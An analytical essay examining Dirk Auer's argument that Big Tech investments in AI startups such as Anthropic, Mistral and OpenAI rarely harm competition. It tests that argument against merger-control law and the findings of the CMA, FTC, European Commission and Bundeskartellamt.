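# Dirk Auer on Big Tech's AI partnerships and acqui-hires

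## Auer's general argument and the merger rules it concerns

Since 2019 the largest technology companies have invested in several leading AI startups or hired their staff without buying the companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later in Mistral, a French developer. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and other staff of Inflection, a chatbot startup, and paid to license its technology. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States then had to decide whether such deals amounted to mergers. Dirk Auer, a scholar of competition law, argues that the deals seldom harm competition and that treating them as disguised mergers would do more damage than the deals themselves.

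Auer works at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research and policy centre that applies economics to law. He joined in 2018 and became its director of competition policy in January 2022 (ICLE, 2022). His ICLE staff biography, *Dirk Auer*, lists competition law, antitrust enforcement and incentives to innovate as his main subjects. He also teaches European competition law at the University of Liège, where he earned his doctorate. He wrote much of his work on AI deals and startup acquisitions with colleagues, chiefly Geoffrey Manne, ICLE's founder and president, and Mario Zúñiga, a senior scholar at ICLE.

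ICLE takes money from companies with an interest in the question. Truth on the Market, the blog where Auer and his colleagues publish commentary, has a disclosure page that lists Amazon, Google and Facebook among ICLE's past or present funders. The list is not presented as complete. The page also discloses that Manne worked for Microsoft from 2006 to 2009, partly on antitrust. The contributors deny that money has ever changed their views. Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic, which is a good reason to check Auer's facts against what the regulators found, but the funding doesn't determine whether his reasoning is sound.

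### What makes a deal a merger

Merger control law lets an authority review, block or undo deals that bring firms under common control or influence. Jurisdictions differ in how much influence they require, and this difference can decide the case for a minority stake (less than half of a company's shares).

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". Two enterprises must cease to be distinct, which happens once one gains material influence over the other's policy, a threshold well below control. A holding of more than 25% of the votes usually confers material influence. The CMA may also examine holdings from about 15%, and in rare cases smaller ones, where a board seat or commercial dependence adds to the investor's influence. The deal must also meet a size test. In 2024, when the CMA took up the AI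 partnerships, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million or the two firms together had to account for at least a quarter of the supply of some product in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. Parliament has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million and added a test for very large buyers that requires no overlap between the two firms. Notification is generally voluntary, and firms may close a deal before the CMA reviews it.

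The European Commission has a higher threshold for reviewing deals. One firm must acquire decisive influence over another, meaning the lasting ability to determine its strategic decisions, for example through a veto over the budget or the choice of senior managers. Under the main test, the firms must also have combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have turnover above €250 million in the EU. A deal for a startup with a huge valuation but little revenue can therefore fall below the turnover thresholds.

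Section 7 of the US Clayton Act has no control test. It forbids the acquisition of "any part" of another company's stock or assets where the effect may be substantially to lessen competition, with an exception for shares that the buyer holds purely as an investment. Section 7 can therefore apply to a minority stake, and the dispute is then about the effect on competition. Auer's point that the big firms did not acquire control of the startups matters most under EU law and less under UK law. In an American case it would count mainly as evidence that harm is unlikely.

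### Killer acquisitions

Much of the present suspicion of startup purchases goes back to a study of drug companies. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) asked whether established firms buy young ones to shut down products that might compete with their own. They open with the example of Questcor, an American company that had a monopoly on a class of hormone drugs. Its product, Acthar, treats infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

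Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and that if a startup's drug reaches the market, each firm will earn 35. The drug is then worth 35 to the startup, while keeping it off the market is worth 65 to the monopolist, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Once the monopolist owns the drug, it has little reason to pay for the remaining trials, because the drug would mostly take sales from its existing product.

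Researchers can test this in drug development because each project's milestones are recorded, whoever owns it. Cunningham and her co-authors followed more than 16,000 projects from more than 4,000 companies over some 25 years. They counted a purchase as overlapping when the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class that worked by the same mechanism. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects bought by firms with no overlap, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. The drop occurred mainly where the buyer faced few competing drugs and had years left on its own patent, as the theory predicts. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which firms must notify the US authorities.

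The economists also tested innocent explanations for the result. It held for targets with a single drug, so buyers were not simply picking the best of several projects. Only 22% of the targets' inventors went to work for the buyer, so acquiring talent was probably not the motive. Cunningham and colleagues conservatively estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They draw no conclusion about the overall effect on society, because the prospect of a buyout may also encourage more people to develop drugs.

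Auer had answered this study before the AI partnerships became an issue. In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne, Bowman and Auer (2022) accept that buyers drop overlapping projects more often, but doubt that an authority can do much with this fact. Few projects continue in either case, 17.5% after a purchase without overlap and 13.4% after a purchase with overlap, and the 23.4% is the relative gap between these two rates. An authority that banned overlapping purchases would stop many harmless deals to catch a few bad ones. Manne, Bowman and Auer also reject the benchmark behind the estimated gains from a ban, which assumes that projects whose purchase was blocked would continue as often as projects that were never acquired (19.9%). They point out that for some of the blocked projects, the alternative to a sale may have been bankruptcy.

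They then argue that the finding may not apply to digital markets. A drug company can see its future competitors years ahead in trial registers. Software firms change direction quickly, users find new purposes for a service, and where patents are weak, a third company can copy whatever the buyer has shelved. The evidence from technology was thin when they wrote. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch had found that the five largest American platforms discontinued the products of 60% of the 175 firms they bought, but had no comparison group to show whether that was unusual. The article weighs this evidence against the value of acquisition as an exit, which lets founders and their backers get their money out. Between 2010 and 2018, buyers acquired 21,844 technology startups for $1.193 trillion, while one data set shows only 331 technology firms going public.

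The reply is stronger against a blanket rule than a narrow one, because the drug study suggests a finer filter than overlap alone, which is overlap combined with a buyer that faces little competition. Future rivals are also hard to spot in software. Manne and colleagues note that when Facebook bought Instagram, it was unclear whether the photo-sharing service would ever compete with Facebook. That uncertainty gives equal reason to hesitate before blocking such a purchase and to doubt that it was harmless.

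### The case for leaving AI partnerships alone

In April 2024 the CMA invited comments on Amazon's deal with Anthropic and Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection. Auer and Zúñiga (2024) replied within a month in *AI Partnerships and Competition* that the inquiries themselves risked doing more harm than good.

They begin with the state of the market, where user numbers were growing fast and new firms were thriving. If the established platforms could easily extend their dominance to generative AI, they reason, companies such as OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic would not have grown as they did, and Meta and Google, with all their data, would not have struggled to win users for their own models. They also argue that a startup needs capital to challenge OpenAI, and that a large technology firm can supply it. In a field moving this fast, an authority that delays the investment for several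 months may end up protecting the market leader.

They see none of the usual signs of a killer acquisition in the deals. They describe the stakes as minority holdings that bring no change of control, and they had seen no reports of exclusivity. They concede that a minority stake can do harm, for instance when two competitors hold shares in each other and so have less incentive to compete. But they regard Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers to the AI developers, and a firm that sells cloud computing (processing power rented over the internet) gains when its customers compete and buy more of it.

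This last step is open to challenge. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, reports that Amazon offered its own Titan models alongside Anthropic's and that Microsoft deployed its own models alongside OpenAI's. A cloud company that also makes models both supplies and competes with the startups it funds, so the reassuring argument about pure suppliers no longer applies to it.

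The rest of the article concerns the harm done by enforcement errors. An authority can block or deter a harmless or beneficial deal (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Auer and Zúñiga believe that regulators, embarrassed by their past leniency towards online platforms, now fear false negatives too much. They consider false positives especially harmful in an industry as important as AI, and see a chance for Britain to attract startups that find EU regulation too heavy. They add that founders need to know they will still be able to sell their companies in all but exceptional cases.

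Manne, Bowman and Auer build on a 1984 argument by Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and antitrust scholar, that courts should weigh the two kinds of error against each other and worry more about false positives. He reasoned that when a court wrongly tolerates a harmful practice, the resulting high prices attract new competitors, who gradually eliminate the harm, but no such force brings back a useful practice that a court wrongly bans.

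A fuller version followed in July 2024, when the US Justice Department asked for views on competition in AI. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) address the fear that incumbents will win because they hold the most data. In this theory, users generate data, data improve the product, and the better product draws more users, until nobody can catch up. They answer mainly that data show diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most. They also argue that the useful data are often public or specific to the task, and that engineering matters more than volume. Google overtook Yahoo in search despite starting with far less data, and TikTok rose against Instagram's much larger user base.

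Their main example in generative AI is ChatGPT, which had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Bard was only weeks old at the time, and by late 2026 Google's Gemini models were among the strongest publicly available, along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. ICLE's five authors had allowed for this, writing that the incumbents' existing services might yet become an advantage once the industry turned to scale and revenue, and that OpenAI's most serious competition might come from the big platforms. Google's recovery supports them on that point, but it also weakens the inference that startups' early success proved the incumbents' resources to be of little use.

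The ICLE comments add several reasons why a startup might prefer a technology giant to an ordinary investor. The giants have plenty of money and are willing to take risks, they can move fast because the sums are small for them, and they own infrastructure the startup can use to grow. A shareholding may also prevent what economists call hold-up, where one partner has to spend heavily on equipment or software that is useful only within the partnership, and the other can then demand better terms. A shared stake reduces the temptation to do so. The comments also draw on the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who argues that the effects of a business practice are hardest to judge in a market's early years, when an authority is most likely to suppress something harmless.

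The comments cover data more thoroughly than computing power, which they mostly present as a benefit of the partnerships. The regulators saw computing power as at least as large a part of the problem as data.

### Why the regulators moved early

In an April 2024 paper, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments forming an "interconnected web" around six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Some of these firms control what a developer needs to build a model (chips, cloud computing, data, skilled staff). Some also control the search engines, phones and office software through which a model reaches its users. The CMA feared that they could use both positions for foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or customers they need, and that partnerships would extend this power along the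 whole chain. These concerns had little to do with buyers burying a product.

Regret partly motivated the regulators. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told American antitrust lawyers that the authority was "determined to apply the lessons of history", meaning the rise of a few dominant platforms over the previous decade. The CMA published her remarks with its own summary of the risks. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made similar remarks about the concentration left by the previous generation of internet companies.

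The CMA accepted that the partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers and said it would judge each on its facts. But it suspected that firms had structured some of them to avoid merger control, and it stepped up its reviews partly to find out which kinds of deal the rules covered. The complaint about delay is weaker under UK law, which does not normally make investors wait for clearance. A review therefore need not delay funding, although the prospect of one may still deter investors.

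Critics of the error-cost argument also challenge its foundation. Easterbrook's asymmetry depends on new competitors arriving to correct a mistake, but a dominant firm that buys startups may be buying those competitors. The more one relies on entry as a cure, the more worrying such purchases should be. A dominant firm can also usually outbid smaller rivals for a new technology, because keeping its lead is worth more to it than catching up is worth to them. The promise of a lucrative exit has drawbacks too. Inventors may turn towards whatever the leader will pay for, and as weaker rivals drop out, there are fewer bidders, so startups sell for less and the incentive to found them falls. Most of these critics' proposals are modest, involving closer scrutiny when the buyer is dominant and the price is high, and sometimes an order to license the technology to rivals instead of a ban.

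The criticism fits outright purchases better than partnerships. A startup that sells a tenth of its shares remains in the market and may compete harder with the money. The criticism applies to partnerships only if the investor gains enough influence, or sufficiently privileged access to the technology, to weaken the startup as a competitor or keep it from the investor's rivals. The regulators' case also depends on the harm being hard to reverse, since otherwise they could wait for evidence. Auer's argument assumes that the investor has little influence and that the startup is free to deal with others. His preference for false negatives also assumes that enough independent developers will keep entering the market to undo whatever harm the authorities miss. An authority can check the investor's influence and the startup's freedom deal by deal, by reading the contracts for votes, vetoes and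 exclusivity clauses. Whether new challengers will keep appearing has to be forecast, and in 2024 neither side had much to base a forecast on beyond the history of earlier platforms.

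## The investments in Anthropic and Mistral

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by the end of March 2024. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the decision that closed the British inquiry, sets out the terms. Amazon held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and the shares would carry no votes. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider. It also agreed to use Amazon's chips for its future models and to offer those models on Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers pay for access to AI models. None of these arrangements was exclusive.

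Google had also invested in Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes, rented computing power to Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its Vertex AI platform. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study, repeats press reports that Google invested $2.55 billion.

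Microsoft's deal with Mistral was much smaller. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft invested €15 million in convertible bonds, part of a €120 million issue in which the chipmaker Nvidia took a larger share. Mistral also committed to buy computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to sell its main commercial models there.

### Small stakes and suppliers' incentives

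Auer and Zúñiga began with the size of the stakes. Amazon had not published its exact share, so they compared its reported $4 billion investment with Anthropic's reported valuation of $18.4 billion. That comes to about 22%, and they concluded that Amazon had neither a majority nor enough votes to control the company. Microsoft's $16 million investment in Mistral, which was worth $2.1 billion, comes to about 0.8%. The Amazon figure is rough, because the share would be nearer 18% if the valuation left out Amazon's own money, and the final number depended on the price at which the notes converted. But Amazon's shares would carry no votes, so the argument that it lacked control was stronger than the article made it.

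They added that the press had reported no board seats or vetoes for either investor, and no exclusivity or other terms that would keep third parties from using the startups' models. The technology industry association CCIA (2024) made much the same argument to the CMA about Amazon.

Their other argument was that a cloud supplier gains when its AI customers compete. Suppose Amazon earns 20 a year from a developer that competes with Anthropic. If Amazon refused to serve it, the developer would probably move to another cloud, and Amazon would lose the 20 and gain nothing. Even if the developer failed and Anthropic's profits rose by 60 as a result, a 22% stake would bring Amazon only about 13, plus its margin on any extra computing power Anthropic bought. A stake of that size therefore gives Amazon little reason to refuse service to Anthropic's competitors.

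The example assumes that other clouds have room and that Amazon has no model of its own to offer the stranded customers. But computing power was scarce in 2023, and FTC staff quote an internal document in which a cloud company admitted it could not serve a growing number of startups. A supplier that can rent out every chip anyway loses little by turning away its partner's competitor. If the customers moved to Amazon's own models instead of Anthropic's, Amazon would keep the whole 60.

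Auer and Zúñiga's concession about competitors that hold shares in each other applies more widely than they allowed, because an investor has less incentive to compete with a startup it partly owns even if the startup holds no shares in return. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, it would lose $10 through its shares for every $100 in profit that its Gemini models took from Claude. The CMA found that the two companies competed directly in developing models, in selling access to them and in chatbots, and it described Gemini and Claude as two of the leading models. Auer and Zúñiga's argument about suppliers fits Google's stake least well, but they did not discuss that deal, which the CMA took up only in July 2024.

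### From control to material influence

The article's argument about Amazon is almost entirely about control, whereas the UK merger test is material influence. British authorities found such influence when the broadcaster BSkyB held 17.9% of its rival ITV in 2007, and again when Amazon took about 16% of the food-delivery company Deliveroo in 2020. The law firm Willkie's briefing *the revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) cites both cases. Amazon's board seat and its supply of cloud computing were both factors in the Deliveroo finding, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*.

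The CMA therefore seemed able to examine a stake of 18% to 22% in a company that runs on Amazon's cloud. The stake carried no votes, which weakened the case for review, though it was unclear by how much. In 2025 the law firm Clifford Chance was still asking the CMA to explain how convertible notes and non-voting shares might contribute to material influence. Under the CMA's current guidance, the ability to influence a company is enough, even if the investor never uses it. Economic dependence counts only if it lets the investor affect the company's strategic commercial decisions.

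In ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (May 2024), a coalition of civil-society groups argued that the deals did confer influence, and treated dependence on the cloud as more important than shares. They argued that switching costs would tie Mistral to Azure for years even without a formal exclusivity clause, and that Microsoft could then steer Mistral away from competing with OpenAI. As evidence, they noted that Mistral had focused on open models, which outsiders can download and adapt, but launched a closed one, Mistral Large, on the day the companies announced the deal. For Anthropic, they cited its use of AWS for its most important work, its apparent obligation to use Amazon's chips, and AWS customers' early access to some features. They asked the CMA to open formal investigations and unwind any deal that proved anticompetitive.

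The timing at Mistral is weak evidence, because a young company has its own reasons to sell its best model instead of giving it away. The CMA decided on 17 May 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired material influence over Mistral. Microsoft had no veto or board seat, and other investors held far larger stakes. Azure made up a fairly modest part of Mistral's contracted computing power, and Mistral Large was soon also on sale through Amazon and the data company Snowflake. The CMA did accept the groups' general point that a cloud or distribution contract can confer influence if the developer comes to depend on it, for instance through exclusivity or limits on how it sells its technology.

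This was a clear success for Auer and Zúñiga, who had written in an article published the day before that it was "all but impossible" for Microsoft to exert significant influence with so small a stake. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) shows that the process took 23 days from the invitation to comment.

The CMA closed its Amazon inquiry on 27 September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and it could not identify any product of which the two companies together supplied 25% in the UK. The deal therefore failed both size tests, regardless of Amazon's influence. But the CMA noted that Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence,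 as could the cloud and distribution agreements. In a separate summary, the CMA also listed a requirement that Anthropic notify Amazon of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This might discourage other bidders, since Amazon could top their offers.

Amazon disclosed its special rights to the CMA on 18 April 2024, in reply to the authority's questions. The CMA learned of Google's side letter with Anthropic on the same day and in the same way, although the first version dated from October 2022. Auer and Zúñiga argued from public information that the deals might not warrant an investigation, but they could not have learned of these terms from press reports, because the terms came out through the inquiry.

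On 19 November 2024 the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had consultation rights too, but no votes or board seats. Other investors held the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, most of it technical. Anthropic also seemed to avoid depending on one company by buying computing power from both Amazon and Google and selling its models through several channels. Having two large rivals as backers may have protected it from each of them. The same reasoning supports Amazon's case, though less strongly, because AWS was Anthropic's primary supplier.

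### What the decisions leave open

The CMA first decides whether a deal is a relevant merger situation, and only then whether it would substantially lessen competition. All three inquiries stopped at the first step, so the CMA did not find that the deals were harmless, only that they did not qualify for review. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, accurately described the outcome when welcoming the CMA's acknowledgement of its "lack of jurisdiction".

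The Amazon decision offers the least reassurance about competition, because a startup with small British sales can still be an important competitor. The other two are more informative, because an investor without influence cannot redirect a startup's strategy, which is one of the main ways such a deal could do harm. A deal could still do harm if its terms shut out other cloud providers or if confidential information reaches a competitor. Those problems fall under the separate UK law on anticompetitive agreements, which the civil-society groups also asked the CMA to apply.

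The CMA's size tests have also changed since 2024. Under its current guidance, it can review a deal if the buyer has more than £350 million in UK turnover and a third of the supply of some product, even if the target sells little in Britain. If Amazon meets this test, the CMA would now have to decide the question of influence it left open then.

### The commitments in the contracts

Auer and Zúñiga wrote that none of the deals entailed any "competitively significant behavioral commitments". The FTC staff report allows only a partial check of that claim, because the agency did not study Mistral. It used its power to demand documents from the companies in three partnerships: Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI.

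The report, published in January 2025, cites press accounts that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with AWS over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. Much of each investment would thus return to the investor as payment for cloud services, which the staff call "circular spending". The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the commitment to Amazon in November 2023, six months before Auer and Zúñiga wrote. Their article dealt with restrictions on third parties' access to the models, and a promise to buy cloud services does not stop anyone from using Claude. But it does commit a very large customer to one supplier for years, which makes it harder for other cloud companies to grow.

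In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. At least one agreement gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The staff anonymised much of this material, so the report does not show which company accepted which term. OpenAI may well have accepted the strictest exclusivity terms, as it had publicly named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. The CMA found that the main supply and distribution arrangements at Anthropic and Mistral were non-exclusive, so Auer and Zúñiga's narrower claim about exclusivity holds up, but their broader claim that the deals carried no significant commitments does not.

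They also left out the technical and financial details that investors received from developers whose products might compete with their own. In a document quoted by the FTC, one cloud company called this a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Another hoped to learn the "art" of refining models from its partner while its own models matured. Designing chips together may simply require this kind of sharing, and the staff did not find that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the study was too quick and narrow to support much of a conclusion. The study is good evidence of what the contracts contained, but much weaker evidence of their effect on competition.

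### The market in 2026

Auer and Zúñiga warned that delaying the investments by several months could have severe consequences. The inquiry held up neither of Amazon's payments. Amazon had paid the full $4 billion before the CMA invited comments in April 2024, and it announced another $4 billion in November, eight weeks after the decision. The inquiry may, however, have discouraged other investors whose plans never became public.

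The later sums are far larger. Amazon has now invested $18 billion, and Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, reported that the two companies held the biggest stakes in Anthropic. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, they will together own more of it than its seven founders, as Fraga (2026) noted in *Google e Amazon já têm mais ações da Anthropic do que seus*. These investments support the argument that large technology firms can finance a challenger on a scale that few others could match. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere on looser terms.

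Anthropic's ties to its backers have also grown. EconoTimes reports that it has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. Cloud marketplaces, where cloud companies resell Anthropic's models, supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic is also much bigger now and has more bargaining power, so these figures do not prove that Amazon or Google can influence it. But the CMA based its 2024 finding about Google partly on Anthropic's freedom to use other suppliers and sales channels, and it cleared that partnership only "in its current form", so an authority reviewing it again would have to weigh quite different facts.

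Anthropic has grown under its investors. In November 2026 it was about a month from its stock-market listing, and Ehsan put the windfall for Amazon and Google at $411 billion. This is strong evidence against the fear that either company would suppress Claude, as a buyer does with a rival's product in a killer acquisition. It also fits Auer and Zúñiga's expectation that the money would help Anthropic compete with OpenAI. But Anthropic's growth doesn't show how much it owes to the partnerships and how much to its own research, and one company's growth is no guide to prices or to how developers without a large backer will fare. At least one company in the FTC study believed that few developers could keep up at the frontier, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough computing power. If that is right, the deals that helped Anthropic grow may have made it harder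 for startups without such partnerships to compete.

The article's remark that Gemini had struggled to gain traction is out of date. Six months later, the CMA counted Gemini among the leading models. This does not show that the remark was wrong when Auer and Zúñiga made it, because model quality is not the same as popularity. But Gemini's rise makes Google's stake in Anthropic more important, because Google now has both a leading model and a large share in the developer of one of its closest competitors.

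## Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the British inquiry, describes the successive contracts between the two companies. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. It was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion in the company.

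Microsoft's investment gave it few formal powers. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business and received any surplus above a cap on investors' earnings. Microsoft's voting rights covered little beyond the usual investor protections. From 2019 it had the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 contracts removed that right.

Microsoft's commercial rights were far stronger. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider and host all its models and services on Azure. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for some technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI as capable as people at most tasks). OpenAI could still sell its own products and decide which models to build. The two companies shared the revenue, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its search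 engine, office software and operating system.

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move there too, and Microsoft promised jobs to all who wanted them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would leave. The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December, suspecting that Microsoft's role in these events had either shown that it controlled OpenAI or given it control.

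Microsoft's ties to OpenAI have since loosened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board that December and gave it up in July 2024. In January 2025 it swapped its exclusive right to supply new computing power for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere what Microsoft did not provide. It also let OpenAI build data centres with other partners through Stargate, a venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only cloud supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models.

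That exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though other companies may now obtain one. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft also keeps a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

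### OpenAI as Auer's example

In their May 2024 article on AI partnerships, Auer and Zúñiga mention OpenAI only twice and do not discuss its contracts with Microsoft, which were not among the deals the CMA had asked about that April. They first cite OpenAI as proof that the established platforms cannot easily extend their dominance to generative AI, and later describe it as the leader that Anthropic and Mistral need money to challenge. Two months later, in comments to the US Justice Department that Auer wrote with four colleagues, ICLE included strategic partnerships in a list of concerns about AI competition that "may be unwarranted".

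The proof is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not develop independently of the platforms. Microsoft had been funding its research and supplying its computers since 2019. One could as easily cite OpenAI to show that an incumbent can expand into a new market by contract, since Microsoft got exclusive rights to the leading models and put them into products that already had strong market positions. The article's two uses of OpenAI are also hard to reconcile. If a challenger needs a technology giant's money to catch OpenAI, then Microsoft's money probably contributed to OpenAI's lead.

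Google and Meta, however, had abundant money, data and computing power, and OpenAI, a startup, still got ahead of them. Microsoft was developing its own models but paid heavily for access to OpenAI's, which suggests that it could not easily build equivalent ones in-house. On this reading, the partnership added a strong competitor to the market, and that competitor also challenged Microsoft. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

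The reply supports only part of the claim. OpenAI's rise is evidence that an incumbent's resources do not guarantee it the best model and that a partnership can produce a rival to other incumbents, but it is weak evidence that a startup can become a leader in AI without an incumbent's help.

### What the three authorities found

Germany reached a conclusion first, in November 2023. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains that German merger law can apply when a company gains a "material competitive influence" over another, whereas EU law requires control. The authority assumed that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But a deal that qualifies only because of its high price must also involve a company with substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. The authority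 saw no sign that Microsoft's influence had deepened by then, so there was nothing new to notify. Its announcement covers the investments and contracts but does not mention the board crisis.

The European Commission examined the deal under its stricter test of control. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 a spokesperson said the Commission first had to find "a change of control on a lasting basis". By the end of June, Microsoft had publicly welcomed the conclusion that its investment gave it no control. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, had meanwhile turned to the rules against abuse of a dominant position. According to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*, she wanted to know whether exclusivity clauses in the partnership could harm competitors. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models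 lasted almost two more years, until the two companies themselves agreed to end it.

The CMA's inquiry took 15 months and was much more thorough. British law recognises three levels of control: material influence, the ability to determine a company's policy (de facto control), and a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved to a higher level.

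On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. It found that the board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors through Altman, but they were not decisive. OpenAI had also raised money from new investors, found other sources of computing power and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence", which it used to bring OpenAI's plans into line with its own, but it could not dictate them.

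All three results fit Auer's general view that such investments do not amount to control. They give less support to the test of influence that Auer and Zúñiga applied to the other deals. That test was based on the size of the stake, board seats, vetoes and exclusivity. Microsoft had no directors at OpenAI and few voting rights, yet two authorities thought it had material influence, and Microsoft agreed. The influence came largely from computing power and licences. OpenAI would have failed the test on exclusivity, which suggests that exclusivity should have more weight in it than votes or board seats.

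The inquiry also showed that outsiders could have known little about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it gave a very different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. This evidence needs some caution. OpenAI was then planning a corporate restructuring and told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use it to gain more influence, so OpenAI may have welcomed the regulator's attention. But the CMA also read both companies' internal documents, which showed Microsoft using its position to exert considerable influence.

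### The cost of waiting

The CMA had twice decided not to investigate the partnership before it opened its inquiry. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because the field was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new contracts, but the CMA took no action because it thought that Microsoft had probably held material influence since 2019 and that the new terms did not change this. UK law gives the authority four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from the merger or from notice of the material facts, whichever is later. That deadline had passed for the 2019 deal by the time the CMA opened its inquiry.

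Germany had a similar difficulty because Microsoft had acquired its influence over OpenAI before OpenAI was large enough to matter there. Neither the British nor the German authority assessed the partnership's effect on competition. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that the British decision concerned only jurisdiction.

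An authority that follows the advice to wait for evidence of harm may find that it can no longer act under merger law, whatever the evidence then shows. But in 2019 nobody could have shown that OpenAI, a research lab with no British sales, was about to become the most important company in its field, and opening a full inquiry into every such investment would waste a great deal of effort. Microsoft and OpenAI also took both major steps away from exclusivity by renegotiating, without an order from any authority. The inquiries may have encouraged Microsoft to make concessions, but OpenAI's demand for computing power had grown so fast that both companies had a commercial reason to change the terms.

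It is harder to say whether exclusivity did much damage while it lasted. The CMA feared that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from competing cloud companies and software firms. In a separate CMA inquiry into the cloud market, customers who answered a survey thought OpenAI's models were the best available. But the inquiry provisionally found in January 2025 that access to AI models had not yet strongly influenced customers' choice of cloud provider, which supports Auer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), however, credits the exclusive right to sell the models with boosting Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. Both can be true if the models won Microsoft extra business without causing many customers to change provider.

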